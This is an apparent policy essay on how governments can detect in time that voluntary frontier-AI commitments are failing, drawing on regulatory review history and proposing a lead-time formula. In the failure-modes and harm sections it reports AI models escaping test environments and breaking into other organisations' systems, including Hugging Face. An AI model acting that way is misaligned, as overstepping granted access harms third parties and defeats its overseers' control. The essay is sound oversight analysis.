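# How a government can tell in time that a voluntary AI regime is failing

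## Voluntary AI regimes and the ways they can fail

A voluntary AI regime is a set of public commitments or guidelines that a government asks AI companies to follow and that no law enforces. A company that publicly agrees to one is a signatory. Most of these regimes concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, which only a few companies build. The United Kingdom and the United States have relied on such commitments since 2023. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 instead puts legal duties on the developers of general-purpose models.

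Governments that rely on companies' promises give up some of the usual ways of finding out what those companies do. A safety law usually requires companies to report and gives an agency the right to inspect them. Under a voluntary regime, officials mostly see what companies choose to show them, and they may learn that a promise was empty only when somebody gets hurt. An evaluation helps if it shows whether the regime is failing before then, while there is still time to replace it.

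### Who has promised what

The British regime has two parts, and the older one has no signatories. In a March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the UK government set out five principles: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a harmful decision. It left existing regulators, such as the data protection authority, to apply the principles in their own fields without any new statute. A company therefore cannot breach the principles themselves, only an older law that a regulator interprets with them in mind.

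The other part of the British regime is model access. The AI Security Institute, a government body that began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI told the government in June 2023 that they would give it early or priority access to their models. At the Bletchley Park summit that November, a larger group of companies backed testing before release. The institute has no legal power to demand a model, so it has to agree with the developer which models it sees, how long before release and with how much access.

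In the United States, seven companies made commitments at the White House on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more, including IBM and Nvidia, joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to let insiders and outsiders attack their models before release to find dangerous flaws, a practice known as red-teaming. They also promised to guard the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), share information about risks, and publish what their models can and cannot do. These promises covered only models more powerful than those available in the summer of 2023. The companies intended them to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

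Sixteen companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. They included American, European, Korean and Emirati firms and one Chinese developer, Zhipu. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In it, the company would set its own thresholds for when a severe risk becomes intolerable and explain how it would keep risks below them. If it could not do so for a model, it agreed not to develop or deploy that model at all.

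US testing arrangements began in August 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI separately agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to new models before and after release. An executive order of 2 June 2026 then established a framework for testing models before release. The framework is also voluntary, so developers can legally decline to take part.

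The newest regime is also the one with the most senior signatures. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the term Trump now uses for AI. The executives, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists them, were Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Sundar Pichai (Google), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Jensen Huang (the chip maker Nvidia), Greg Brockman (OpenAI) and Elon Musk (xAI). The document, which also goes by the name "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", runs to two pages, one of them signatures. It contains four commitments for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

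- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. The controls are to cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and companies are to ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
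- An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone above and sees that the company acts on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly on standards and best practices. They accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

The accord set no deadlines, so for nine weeks there was no way to tell whether a company was late. On 3 December 2026, the White House published deadlines agreed with the companies. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is to have formed its internal team, hired an external auditor and announced a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and to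 "aim" to hold a meeting of the independent board committee. The pledges remain voluntary. The December list of companies includes SpaceX in place of xAI, which was on the September list, and this matters for recording exactly which legal entity made each pledge.

### What follows a broken promise

The commitments of 2023 and 2024 set no penalty for a breach. A company that breaks one risks embarrassment. In the United States it might also face the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against businesses that deceive consumers, though such a case would depend on consumer law and would be slow. If a developer withholds a model from the British institute, the institute can complain or ask ministers to do so.

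The accord also lacks an announced enforcement mechanism, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. He said that authorities including the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA would catch bad uses of AI. Duball notes that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, the agency best placed to hold a company to its public statements.

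Somewhat more pressure comes from the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. In October its leaders warned companies that late notification of incidents and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). One of its vice chairs, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build a reporting system that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards). Yet the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October, so it is hard to say what it would do to a company that fell short. The charter it adopted that day set a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. That period ends in mid-February 2027,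 less than two weeks after the last of the companies' deadlines. The companies have set no date by which the auditors must finish, so the government may well have to decide before any auditor has reported.

Courts offer another route, but generally only after harm has occurred. OpenAI faces a class action over an incident in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The plaintiffs rely on a Californian computer-crime statute and argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. Their claim rests on the break-in, so they would have had little to sue over if OpenAI had skipped a promised test and no incident had followed.

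### The case for and the case against

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Supporters of voluntary regimes would describe them more favorably, and their case has some strength.

They point first to speed. Six companies accepted the accord in a day, while Congress was at an impasse over AI and the President opposed legislation. A related advantage is flexibility, which the UK government stressed in the 2023 white paper. It feared that rigid statutory requirements would hold back innovation and slow its own response to new developments. Some later evidence supports the fear. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said in September 2026 that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the legislative ideas of a House task force on AI. If Congress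 had enacted them, it might now be repealing them. A voluntary text is easier to revise, provided someone takes on the work.

Trump argued that the models are so complex that an outsider can hardly understand them. Developers do know their own systems best, and an agency with few engineers could write rules that miss the danger. There is also a case for waiting to legislate, so that companies can try out practices first and legislators can later copy whatever has worked. Zuckerberg described the accord as "a start". Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, called the self-regulatory framework in many ways a positive step but said it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

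Critics doubt that developers have the incentive to police themselves. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, told the broadcaster NPR that developers are in a race that drives unsafe decisions, and that the American public bears the costs. He sees liability, regulation and an end to the race as the only remedies. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Tom Wheeler once chaired the US communications regulator, so he is used to the regulator setting those terms. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, questions the external audit, asking who audits the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules about who may do the work, which is a reason to discount her remedy. Her question still matters,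 because under the December deadlines each company hires its own auditor.

The two camps disagree mainly about how far a company's own interest in safety extends. Huang said after the White House meeting that there is no conflict between innovation and safety. That is plausible for accidents that embarrass the developer and drive away its customers, but much less so for harms to third parties, or for precautions that delay a developer by months while a rival keeps going. Amodei, who signed the accord, has also been the most vocal developer in favor of slowing frontier development, and he said on the day that how to address the risks was still under discussion. A signatory can thus believe that the promises are worth making but insufficient.

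Some supporters of voluntary regimes argue that only the developers understand the models well enough to write the rules. If so, only the developers are in a position to notice when someone breaks them.

### Four ways to fail

A voluntary AI regime can fail in four ways, and a government that confuses them will look for evidence in the wrong place and choose the wrong remedy.

**Companies do not join.** Amazon and Microsoft signed both the 2023 White House commitments and the Seoul commitments, but neither company is among the six signatories of the accord, and no Chinese developer is. How much this matters depends much more on what the absent companies can build than on how many there are. One capable developer outside the regime may pose more risk than ten minor ones. Absence is the easiest failure to see, since anyone can read a list of signatures. It is harder to see when a signatory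 merges, moves its research into a new entity or stops mentioning the commitment.

**Companies join but do not comply.** This is a failure of adherence, which means doing what one promised. Several Seoul signatories had published no safety framework when the Paris summit opened. These failures were easy to see because the promise named a document and a date. The accord's audit promise sets a date for hiring an auditor but none for finishing the audit. A company that has hired nobody by 31 December 2026 has broken its word, but a company whose auditor is still at work two years later has not.

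**Companies comply, but the promises are too weak to reduce the risk.** Under the Seoul commitments, a developer that sets its threshold for intolerable risk very high can keep every commitment and still release a dangerous model. The accord's signatories promised to monitor capabilities and fix the problems they find, but none of its four commitments names a level of danger at which a company must hold a model back. In January each company will write the minimum standards that its own auditor can then check it against. This is essentially Wheeler's complaint, and perfect compliance would not address it.

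**New capabilities outpace the promises.** The commitments were once adequate, but the technology has since changed. Testing before release is the clearest case. The 2023 signatories treated testing as a safe stage, in which a company learns what a model can do before releasing it to the public. By the autumn of 2026, testing had itself led to incidents. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that Meta and OpenAI also disclosed testing incidents. Each of these incidents could have happened at a company that kept its promise to test before release. The accord's language about models that hack in unintended ways is an attempt to address this gap.

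Each kind of failure needs a different remedy. If companies haven't joined, the government needs to persuade them or pass a law that covers everyone. If companies break their promises, the breaches need to be made public and penalized in some way. Weak promises need rewriting, and checking compliance won't help. Promises that technology has outpaced also need rewriting, along with a schedule that brings the next revision sooner. One failure can also hide another. For example, the published share of promises kept will rise if companies make easier promises or if the least careful signatory leaves.

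### Why failure comes before harm

A regime fails when the risk it leaves in place becomes too high. Harm usually comes later, because someone also has to misuse the model, or the model has to act badly in a setting where its actions matter, and any other defences have to fail too.

A voluntary regime can fail years before a catastrophe occurs. Suppose that a regime has failed so badly that each year brings a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe. The chance of getting through two years without one is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, and the chance of getting through five is still about 59 per cent. A minister who waits for a catastrophe as proof of failure would, more often than not, spend those five years believing that all was well. Quiet years are therefore weak evidence that a regime works, and somebody could have discovered the failure during them.

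The signs that can be found during the interval depend on the failure. They include missing signatures, missed dates, thresholds set too high, tests that a new model passes easily, and near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Anthropic's four cases may be near misses. The Hugging Face break-in is the best recent example of how early the signs can appear. According to a New York Times report relayed by Duball, OpenAI staff had raised concerns about model cybersecurity months beforehand, and the company had ignored them. Company emails seen by the newspaper indicated that executives had pressed for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. The account relies on one newspaper's reading of internal messages and does not establish that better checks would have prevented the break-in, but it suggests that people inside the company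 could see a weakness well before it harmed anyone outside.

Those people were inside the company, however, and the government was not. When a regime fails before harm occurs, only someone with access to the signs can see the failure that early. The time between failure and harm can also shrink. If a model gains a dangerous ability in a single training run and escapes its test environment the same week, the regime may be outpaced and the harm done before any official starts to investigate. Of the four failures, outpacing leaves the least time to respond, and a yearly review is least suited to catching it.

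### Monitoring, evaluation, outputs and outcomes

"Monitoring" and "evaluation" have different meanings in policy work and in AI. For officials who check on policies, monitoring is the routine collection of information while a measure is running, such as who has signed, which documents have appeared and how many incidents companies have reported. Evaluation is a judgement, made at a chosen time and partly from that information, about whether the measure is working, for whom and why. AI developers use "monitoring" for watching a model's behaviour and "evaluation" for a test of what a model can do. The external evaluator in the accord assesses a company's controls, while an evaluator of the accord would have to judge whether those controls, across all six companies, make the public any safer.

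An output is what a measure directly produces, and an outcome is the change in the world that the outputs are supposed to bring about. Published safety frameworks and completed model tests are outputs. Outcomes include a developer delaying a release to repair a flaw that a test found, and a lower chance that a criminal can use the model to build a weapon.

All five items on the December list are outputs: a team, an auditor, a roadmap, a set of standards and a meeting. These are reasonable early requirements, because outputs come before results and are easy to verify, and a company that cannot hire an auditor in three months is unlikely to manage anything harder. But every company could meet every deadline without reducing the risk from its models.

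Judging a voluntary regime requires answering two questions beyond counting its outputs. The first is additionality, the part of a change that would not have happened without the regime. Large developers ran safety teams before September 2026, so a company that only renames an existing team by 31 December meets the deadline without changing anything. The second is sufficiency, whether the remaining risk is low enough, whatever the cause. A regime may bring about a real improvement that still leaves the public in danger, or the risk may be low for reasons unrelated to anyone's promises, for instance because the models cannot yet do much damage. A government needs to assess additionality to decide whether to keep the regime, and sufficiency to know whether people are safe in the meantime.

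## Reviews that came too late, measured the wrong thing or were ignored

Governments can already check whether a measure met its aims through a post-implementation review, a formal evaluation carried out some years after the measure starts. Britain's record with these reviews is discouraging, and anyone who plans to evaluate a voluntary AI regime should know what went wrong before using the method. Several of the cases below concern binding rules or official guidance, but they are still relevant because they show how governments behave after promising a review. A department that misses a review required by Parliament will probably do no better with an optional one.

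### Missing a legal deadline

The British duty dates from the *Small Business, Enterprise and Employment Act 2015*. It covers secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under powers Parliament has given them, where those rules regulate businesses or voluntary bodies. Under section 28, ministers must either write a review clause into the rules or publish a statement that a review would not be appropriate. A review clause requires the minister to publish a report, within five years of the rules taking effect, on how far they have met their original objectives. Further reports are due every five years. According to the notes that accompany the Act, each five-year period starts on the date of the last report, so delays accumulate. If a department publishes its first review in year eight instead of year five, the next is due in year 13 instead of year ten.

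These review requirements do not cover the British AI regime, because the government issued the five principles of 2023 and arranged access to models without making secondary legislation. No minister has to review the principles or the access arrangements by a set date.

Parliament had good reason to require reviews. The National Audit Office sampled regulations from 2005 for *What happened next?*, an inquiry by the Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee. After four years, departments had fully reviewed 29 per cent of them and had not evaluated 46 per cent at all. The new duty seemed to help for a while. According to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Is regulation working as intended?* (2021), departments completed 72 per cent of the required reviews on time between 2016 and 2018, but less than 40 per cent in the two years before September 2021. That committee, an independent body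 that checks the government's evidence for new rules, attributed part of the fall to Covid-19 but called the problem "long term and systemic".

By 2022 nobody knew how many reviews departments were doing. Christopher Carr ran the Better Regulation Executive, the government unit responsible for the system. In evidence for the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *The quality of impact assessments* (2022), he estimated that departments reviewed between 25 and 40 per cent of instruments, and said he knew of nobody with an overview. The committee published its report, *Losing Impact*, that October. According to the accompanying House of Lords notice, *Why the government's impact assessment system is failing Parliament and the public* (2022), nearly half of instruments had gone without a legally required review, whereas Carr's estimate implies 60 to 75 per cent. The two figures may count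 different things, but nobody could check without a complete list of the rules due for review.

The peers blamed the lack of any central authority to enforce the duty. In a later report, the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee recalled that it had asked for effective penalties as well as support for departments. Carr blamed incentives, saying that "the focus in government policy is always on what is new". He suggested letting a department count a regulation towards the government's targets only after a review had shown what the regulation achieved. A government could easily apply the same idea to AI by not citing a voluntary accord as an achievement until somebody had evaluated it.

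Poor evidence also weakens reviews. The Regulatory Policy Committee found in 2021 that more than one in five of the impact assessments it had seen, the documents in which departments predict a rule's effects, had a weak or very weak plan for monitoring and evaluation. When a rule with a weak plan is reviewed five years later, the reviewer has to rely on whatever data exist. Often the reviewer also had little to do with putting the rule into practice and does not understand its effects well.

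### What publishing the names achieved

In April 2025, at the government's request, the committee began naming the departments responsible. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *RPC publishes league table of departments lagging on regulatory evaluation* (2025) counted 85 overdue reviews, more than 40 per cent of them on transport measures, and gave the dates by which the heads of the worst departments had promised to catch up. By December the total had fallen to 47. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Progress stalls on post-implementation reviews* (2026) reported that it was still 47 the following spring, because new reviews were falling overdue while departments worked through the old ones. In November 2026 it was 40. Gibson's *Departments are still failing to meet their legal obligations to review regulations* (2026) notes that departments receive a reminder 12 months before each review date.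 Stephen Gibson, who chairs the committee, has had to write to several permanent secretaries, the civil servants who run departments, more than once.

The environment department improved most and is now up to date. Local Government Lawyer's *Regulator criticises Government departments for failing to hold post-implementation reviews* had reported that 49 of the department's 56 reviews were late or missing. The other seven were not yet due, so the department had missed every deadline so far. The transport department has cleared much of its old backlog, but it missed its promised finish date of June 2025 and now promises March 2027.

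Publicity probably explains some of the fall from 85 to 40, since the total had caused concern for years but halved within 19 months of the first league table. The fall slightly overstates how many reviews departments completed, because some came off the list for other reasons. New legislation made one of the science department's reviews unnecessary, and a Treasury review was dropped because a financial stability committee already looks at the subject every year. The UK government's *Post-implementation reviews outstanding across government 2015 to 2026* (2026) warns that its data are not definitive.

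Given this record, a voluntary AI regime should have a fixed review date that does not move when an earlier review is late. An organisation outside the sponsoring department should control that date and publicly report every missed review. The sponsor also has to collect data from the day the regime begins, because an evaluator cannot later observe what companies were doing at the start.

### Less time for measures made in haste

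Australia's federal government normally requires an impact analysis before a significant decision. According to the Office of Impact Analysis' *Post-implementation Reviews* (2026), agencies must review a measure afterwards if it has substantial impacts, if the Prime Minister exempted it from the analysis or if the agency did not comply with the requirement. Agencies have five years to review a measure with substantial impacts, but only two if the analysis was missing or inadequate. The office publishes lists of outstanding and completed reviews.

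That rule makes sense for voluntary AI regimes, which governments often agree to in a hurry. Six companies accepted the White House accord in a day, and nobody published an estimate of its effects beforehand. Carr told the Lords that speed was the main cause of poor evidence, because the analysis gets weaker the faster ministers want a policy. The public can reasonably expect an earlier check from a government that skips the analysis.

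By 13 March 2024, Australia's Office of Impact Analysis (2024) had recorded 83 completed reviews and another 14 that agencies no longer had to do because the regulation had lapsed or the government had dropped the policy. About one case in seven had therefore closed without anyone establishing whether the measure worked. The problem would be worse for AI regimes, which companies and governments rewrite often. If each new text cancelled the review of the old one, a government could revise its accord every 18 months and never learn whether it worked. The duty to review should be tied to the problem, such as dangerous capabilities reaching the public, so that it carries over when the text changes.

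### Fire-safety guidance before Grenfell

A late review of most regulations prolongs a needless cost, but a late review of safety rules can do far more harm. Approved Document B is the government's statutory guidance on how buildings in England can meet the fire-safety requirements of the Building Regulations. Unlike a voluntary regime, it is backed by legal requirements, which builders must meet even if they depart from the guidance. But as in a voluntary regime, companies can point to compliance with a text as proof of safety. If the text is wrong, even careful companies repeat the error.

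In July 2009 a fire at Lakanal House, a tower block in south London, killed six people. In March 2013 the coroner recommended that the government review Approved Document B, particularly on how fire spreads over a building's outside walls. The responsible department replied that it expected to publish a new edition in 2016–17. The new edition had not appeared by 14 June 2017, when fire spread up the combustible cladding of Grenfell Tower in west London and killed 72 people.

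The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* examines the government's response to the Lakanal House fire and the responsible department's conduct from 2013 to 2017. It concluded that by 2016 the department knew combustible cladding on tall buildings was dangerous and failed to act. It also found that enthusiasm for deregulation so dominated the department's thinking that officials delayed or disregarded matters affecting people's lives.

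A punctual review might not have saved the tower. Contractors finished refurbishing it in 2016, so a new edition on the promised date would have arrived after the cladding was on the walls. The inquiry also found that those walls did not comply with the existing Building Regulations, and clearer guidance might not have stopped people who were already breaking the rules. But the department received a specific warning in 2013, while the refurbishment was still in preparation, and made it part of a general overhaul with a distant date. It could have sent builders and building inspectors a short circular on external walls within months.

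An AI evaluation also needs to separate urgent findings from its full report. Suppose evaluators discover halfway through a two-year study that developers can meet a testing commitment with a test that misses a dangerous ability. They should be able to publish that finding at once, and the government should have to answer it within weeks.

The general overhaul is still under way. The government has since banned combustible materials from the external walls of tall residential buildings and amended the guidance, but the inquiry asked for a full review of Approved Document B and a revised version as soon as possible. According to the UK government's *Progress report May 2026* (2026), the government has accepted that recommendation in full and held a consultation. It plans to publish in 2027, 14 years after the coroner's letter, its proposals for updating the document.

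### Counting safety reports in Tempe

A review done on time can still mislead if it measures the wrong thing. American policy on automated vehicles closely parallels the AI commitments because it also relied on companies to publish documents about their own safety.

In September 2017 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator of car safety, invited companies that were testing automated vehicles to publish voluntary safety self-assessments. Its guidance listed 12 subjects, including how a vehicle detects objects, how it reaches a safe state when something fails, how the company validates its system and how it protects the vehicle from hackers. The regulator later kept a public index of the assessments, but it did not approve them or judge whether a company's precautions were adequate. Anyone could count the companies that had published an assessment, but the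 count did not show whether their testing was safe.

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot regulate, published its findings in November 2019. The vehicle's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded her previous path, so it never correctly predicted where she was going. Uber had also programmed a one-second pause before emergency braking to avoid false alarms. The operator, whose job was to step in, had been looking at a video on her phone. The board named her inattention as the probable cause and listed contributing factors including Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, its poor supervision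 of operators and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

Uber published its first self-assessment in November 2018, within eight months of the crash. An indicator that counted publications would then have changed Uber's rating from bad to good, even though nobody in the federal government had to assess the document. BP's managers at the Texas City refinery made a related mistake before the 2005 explosion there, when they took low personal injury rates as a sign that the plant was safe.

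The board recommended that the regulator require every company testing on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment. It also recommended that the regulator continually evaluate those assessments to determine whether each company's safeguards were appropriate, including how it kept its operators attentive. Both changes were needed, because otherwise the regulator would have either collected assessments that no official had judged or missed the companies that submitted nothing. In June 2021 the regulator ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, but crash reports come after the harm and do not show whether the next company's plan is sound.

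The reasons to stop at publication were that the technology was immature, companies were trying very different designs, and an official grade might have locked in one approach or looked like a government endorsement. Developers make the same points about frontier AI. These are good arguments against certifying a company as safe, but weaker ones against telling it that its plan omits something. A reviewer can point out that a document contains no threshold, or describes no check on the people running a test, without approving the rest.

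Evaluators could make the same error with the AI commitments, because published frameworks and hired auditors are just as easy to count. An evaluation should record them, but its plan also has to specify in advance what an adequate document contains and name someone with the expertise to read what the companies produce.

### The press's 18-month trial

British newspapers went through the kind of trial that many people now propose for AI companies. After complaints about intrusions into private lives, the government appointed a committee under the barrister David Calcutt. In 1990 the committee recommended giving self-regulation one last chance. The industry would replace its Press Council with a Press Complaints Commission, which would have 18 months to show that it could work. If it failed, Parliament should create a statutory system for handling complaints. The government accepted the plan,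 and the commission opened in January 1991.

The trial was well designed as an evaluation because it had a limited term and a stated question, the alternative was already written down, and the evaluator knew the subject. In July 1992, on schedule, ministers asked Calcutt to assess the results. He reported in January 1993 that the commission was not an effective regulator. The newspaper industry had set it up, paid for it and written the code it applied, and he thought the code favoured the industry too much. He recommended a statutory tribunal.

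Ministers deliberated for two and a half years, then decided against one in July 1995, and the commission carried on. In 2009 it reported that it had found no evidence of phone hacking at the *News of the World* beyond the case for which one reporter had already gone to prison. It later withdrew that conclusion. In July 2011 the public learned that people working for the newspaper had intercepted the voicemail of Milly Dowler, a murdered schoolgirl. The scandal forced the government to act, more than 18 years after it had received Calcutt's verdict, and it set up an inquiry under the judge Brian Leveson. He concluded in November 2012 that the commission had never really been a regulator and had only handled complaints.

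Their refusal was at least partly principled. A statutory tribunal for newspapers is a threat to free expression, and many people who disliked the tabloids opposed it for that reason. But the objection was just as strong in 1990, when ministers accepted a trial that was supposed to end in a tribunal if the newspapers failed. A government should work out whether it would impose the consequence before the trial starts. Otherwise the companies on trial may guess that it won't, and the threat will do little to improve their conduct.

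Similar objections can be made to an AI law. Ministers who have promised to legislate if self-regulation fails may conclude, when the verdict comes, that a law would slow a national industry or give China an advantage. They may also depend on the companies for investment or defence contracts, as ministers in the 1990s depended on newspapers for favourable coverage. A government should therefore debate these points when it launches the regime and write down which consequence it is prepared to accept.

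Ministers also ignore reviews in less dramatic ways. *Lack of government action could be leaving ineffective or out-of-date regulation* (2024), by the Regulatory Policy Committee, reports that around a third of the post-implementation reviews the committee receives recommend revising the regulation. Some of them recommend extending a rule that works well, so the figure is not a failure rate. But the committee's *From review to reform* (2026) describes many cases in which a review found a problem, the evidence supported a change and the department did nothing. The committee wants every review that recommends change to include an action plan, a timetable, a named official or team responsible, and a way of tracking progress. These requirements are sensible, but they take effect only after the findings are in, when the department has most reason to resist them.

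Governments set up some independent policy reviews to defer or avoid a decision, according to *Reviewing reviews* (Paxton and Rutter, 2025), a study for the Institute for Government, a London think tank. It advises reviewers to talk frankly with the commissioning minister about motives before starting work. An outside evaluator of an AI regime could also ask the minister to state those motives in writing, along with what the government would do if the evaluation were unfavourable.

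### The AI evaluation framework that Britain promised

In its March 2023 white paper on AI, the UK government promised to publish proposals within a year for a central framework to monitor and evaluate its approach. The proposals were to cover metrics, data sources and any thresholds or triggers for further intervention, and a first evaluation report would follow. If officials had carried out this plan, Britain would have had much of what a voluntary regime needs at an early stage.

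Eleven months after the white paper, the government was still preparing to consult on how to assess the regime. In the official response to comments on the white paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the Secretary of State, Michelle Donelan, announced targeted consultations on a register of AI risks and on the monitoring and evaluation framework. The summary said the consultation on assessing the regime would take place in "the coming months". It also accepted that every country would eventually need binding rules for AI, and said the government would legislate "when we are confident that it is the right thing to do". Ministers did not say how they would measure that confidence, although the framework was the obvious place to do so.

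No published framework appears to have followed. Officials may well have drafted metrics that they never released, and a targeted consultation goes only to selected organisations and may leave no public record. The Conservative government lost the general election in July 2024, five months after its response. Labour promised binding requirements for the developers of the most powerful models but repeatedly delayed the legislation, so the voluntary arrangements stayed in place without the evaluation that was supposed to accompany them.

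The science department ceased to exist in the summer of 2026. Gibson records that its work went partly to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade and partly to an enlarged culture and digital department. He also shows that the science department missed its own April 2026 deadline for clearing its backlog of reviews required by law. In November, two of its reviews were still overdue at the business department, and the new culture department had three overdue reviews, although the old one had had none. If reviews required by law can fall behind during a reorganisation like this, an unpublished plan for a voluntary regime is unlikely to fare better. Anyone now starting an evaluation of the British regime should ask both successor departments for the draft framework, any list of metrics and the replies to the consultation.

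A missing baseline, the record of how things stood when the regime began, is harder to repair. Without one, an evaluator in 2027 will have to reconstruct from published documents and interviews what developers tested in 2023 and which precautions they would have taken anyway. In its 2009 inquiry, the Lords committee recommended that departments state a clear baseline for every measure and keep an online register of the reviews they had promised, partly so that the promises would survive a reorganisation of government. Ministers accepted most of its recommendations. A voluntary AI regime needs both a baseline and a register from its first day, with the register kept by a body likely to survive the next reorganisation.

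## Setting the date by which failure must be known

Britain's five-year review clauses set the same interval no matter how quickly the danger a rule addresses is growing. That may matter little for rules on food labels. For frontier AI, a government should first estimate when serious harm becomes likely, then count back the time it would need for each step it has to take before then.

### The lead-time inequality

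An evaluation is in time only if

E + D + L + F < H

Each term is a number of months, and the count starts on the day evaluators begin to collect evidence.

- E (evidence) is the time evaluators need to judge whether the regime is failing. It includes building any test that does not exist yet.
- D (decision) runs from the evaluators' report to the day ministers commit themselves to replacing the regime.
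- L (legislation) runs from that commitment to the day the law passes. It covers drafting, consultation and the wait for a slot in the legislature's timetable.
- F (force) runs from the day the law passes to the day companies have to obey it.
- H (harm) is the time until the chance of serious harm under the existing regime reaches a level that the government has decided it will not accept.

D + L + F is the lead time between learning that a regime is failing and having a replacement in force. The government therefore has to know of the failure by month H − (D + L + F), and evaluators have to start work at least E months earlier.

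H needs the most careful definition. The government has to name a specific harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals, and the highest yearly chance of that harm it will tolerate. The harm must also be one that a law could still prevent. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back, so for downloadable models H ends on the day of release, even if nobody misuses the model until a year later.

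### How long legislation has taken

Britain has already replaced one voluntary technology code with law. In October 2018 the government published a code of practice for the security of internet-connected consumer devices such as baby monitors and doorbells. Manufacturers showed little interest in it, as Bristows' *Spring 2024 a safer era for connectable products* notes, and in January 2020 ministers announced that they would legislate. The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act received Royal Assent on 6 December 2022, according to Burges Salmon's *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022*. The Act left the security requirements to regulations, which were published in full draft in April 2023, signed on 14 September and took effect on 29 April 2024, according to the UK government's *The UK Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Product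 Security) regime*.

| Stage | Period | Months (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary code to decision to legislate | October 2018 to January 2020 | 15 |
| Decision to bill in Parliament | January 2020 to late 2021 | 22 |
| Bill to Royal Assent | Late 2021 to December 2022 | 12 |
| Royal Assent to rules in force | December 2022 to April 2024 | 17 |
| Total | | 66 |

The longest stage was the wait between the decision and the bill, which planners can easily overlook because nothing visible happens in it. Covid-19 probably explains part of the wait, and officials were still publishing supporting research in July 2020 and April 2021. The law's content was not the obstacle, since it has only three security requirements: no shared or easily guessed passwords, a way to report security flaws, and a published minimum period for updates. The UK government's *Secure by design* confirms that officials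 took these from the voluntary code and an existing technical standard. Even so, the rules came into force 51 months after the decision.

The European Union's AI Act also took 51 months to reach the developers of general-purpose models. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and the duties on those developers applied from August 2025. That count excludes the time the Commission took to decide on a proposal and the further year before it could fine developers. The 2021 proposal contained no duties specific to general-purpose models. Negotiators added them to the existing bill after the technology had advanced, and they applied 26 months after the European Parliament adopted its position in June 2023.

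In the United States, three members of Congress have proposed the SAFE AI Act, which would cover the same ground as the White House accord. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reporting and civil penalties for frontier developers. Most of the measures would start 18 months after passage, a delay that *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies as the bill's biggest problem. If Congress passed the draft on 1 July 2027, most duties would begin in January 2029, but the Commerce Secretary would have the power to halt a dangerous model almost at once.

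### A worked example

Suppose that a voluntary regime begins on 1 January 2027 and evaluators start collecting evidence the same day. They need six months. Ministers take three months to decide, the legislature takes 12 to pass a law and companies get 12 to prepare for it:

6 + 3 + 12 + 12 = 33 months

The lead time is 27 months, including a three-month margin. If serious harm becomes likely in month 36, ministers have to know of the failure by month 9, the end of September 2027. The replacement then takes effect on 1 October 2029.

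Now suppose the government waits for a review that reports in month 60, as it would under the British five-year rule. With the same lead time, the replacement takes effect in month 87, on 1 April 2034. By then, under these assumptions, the public will have gone more than four years without adequate protection.

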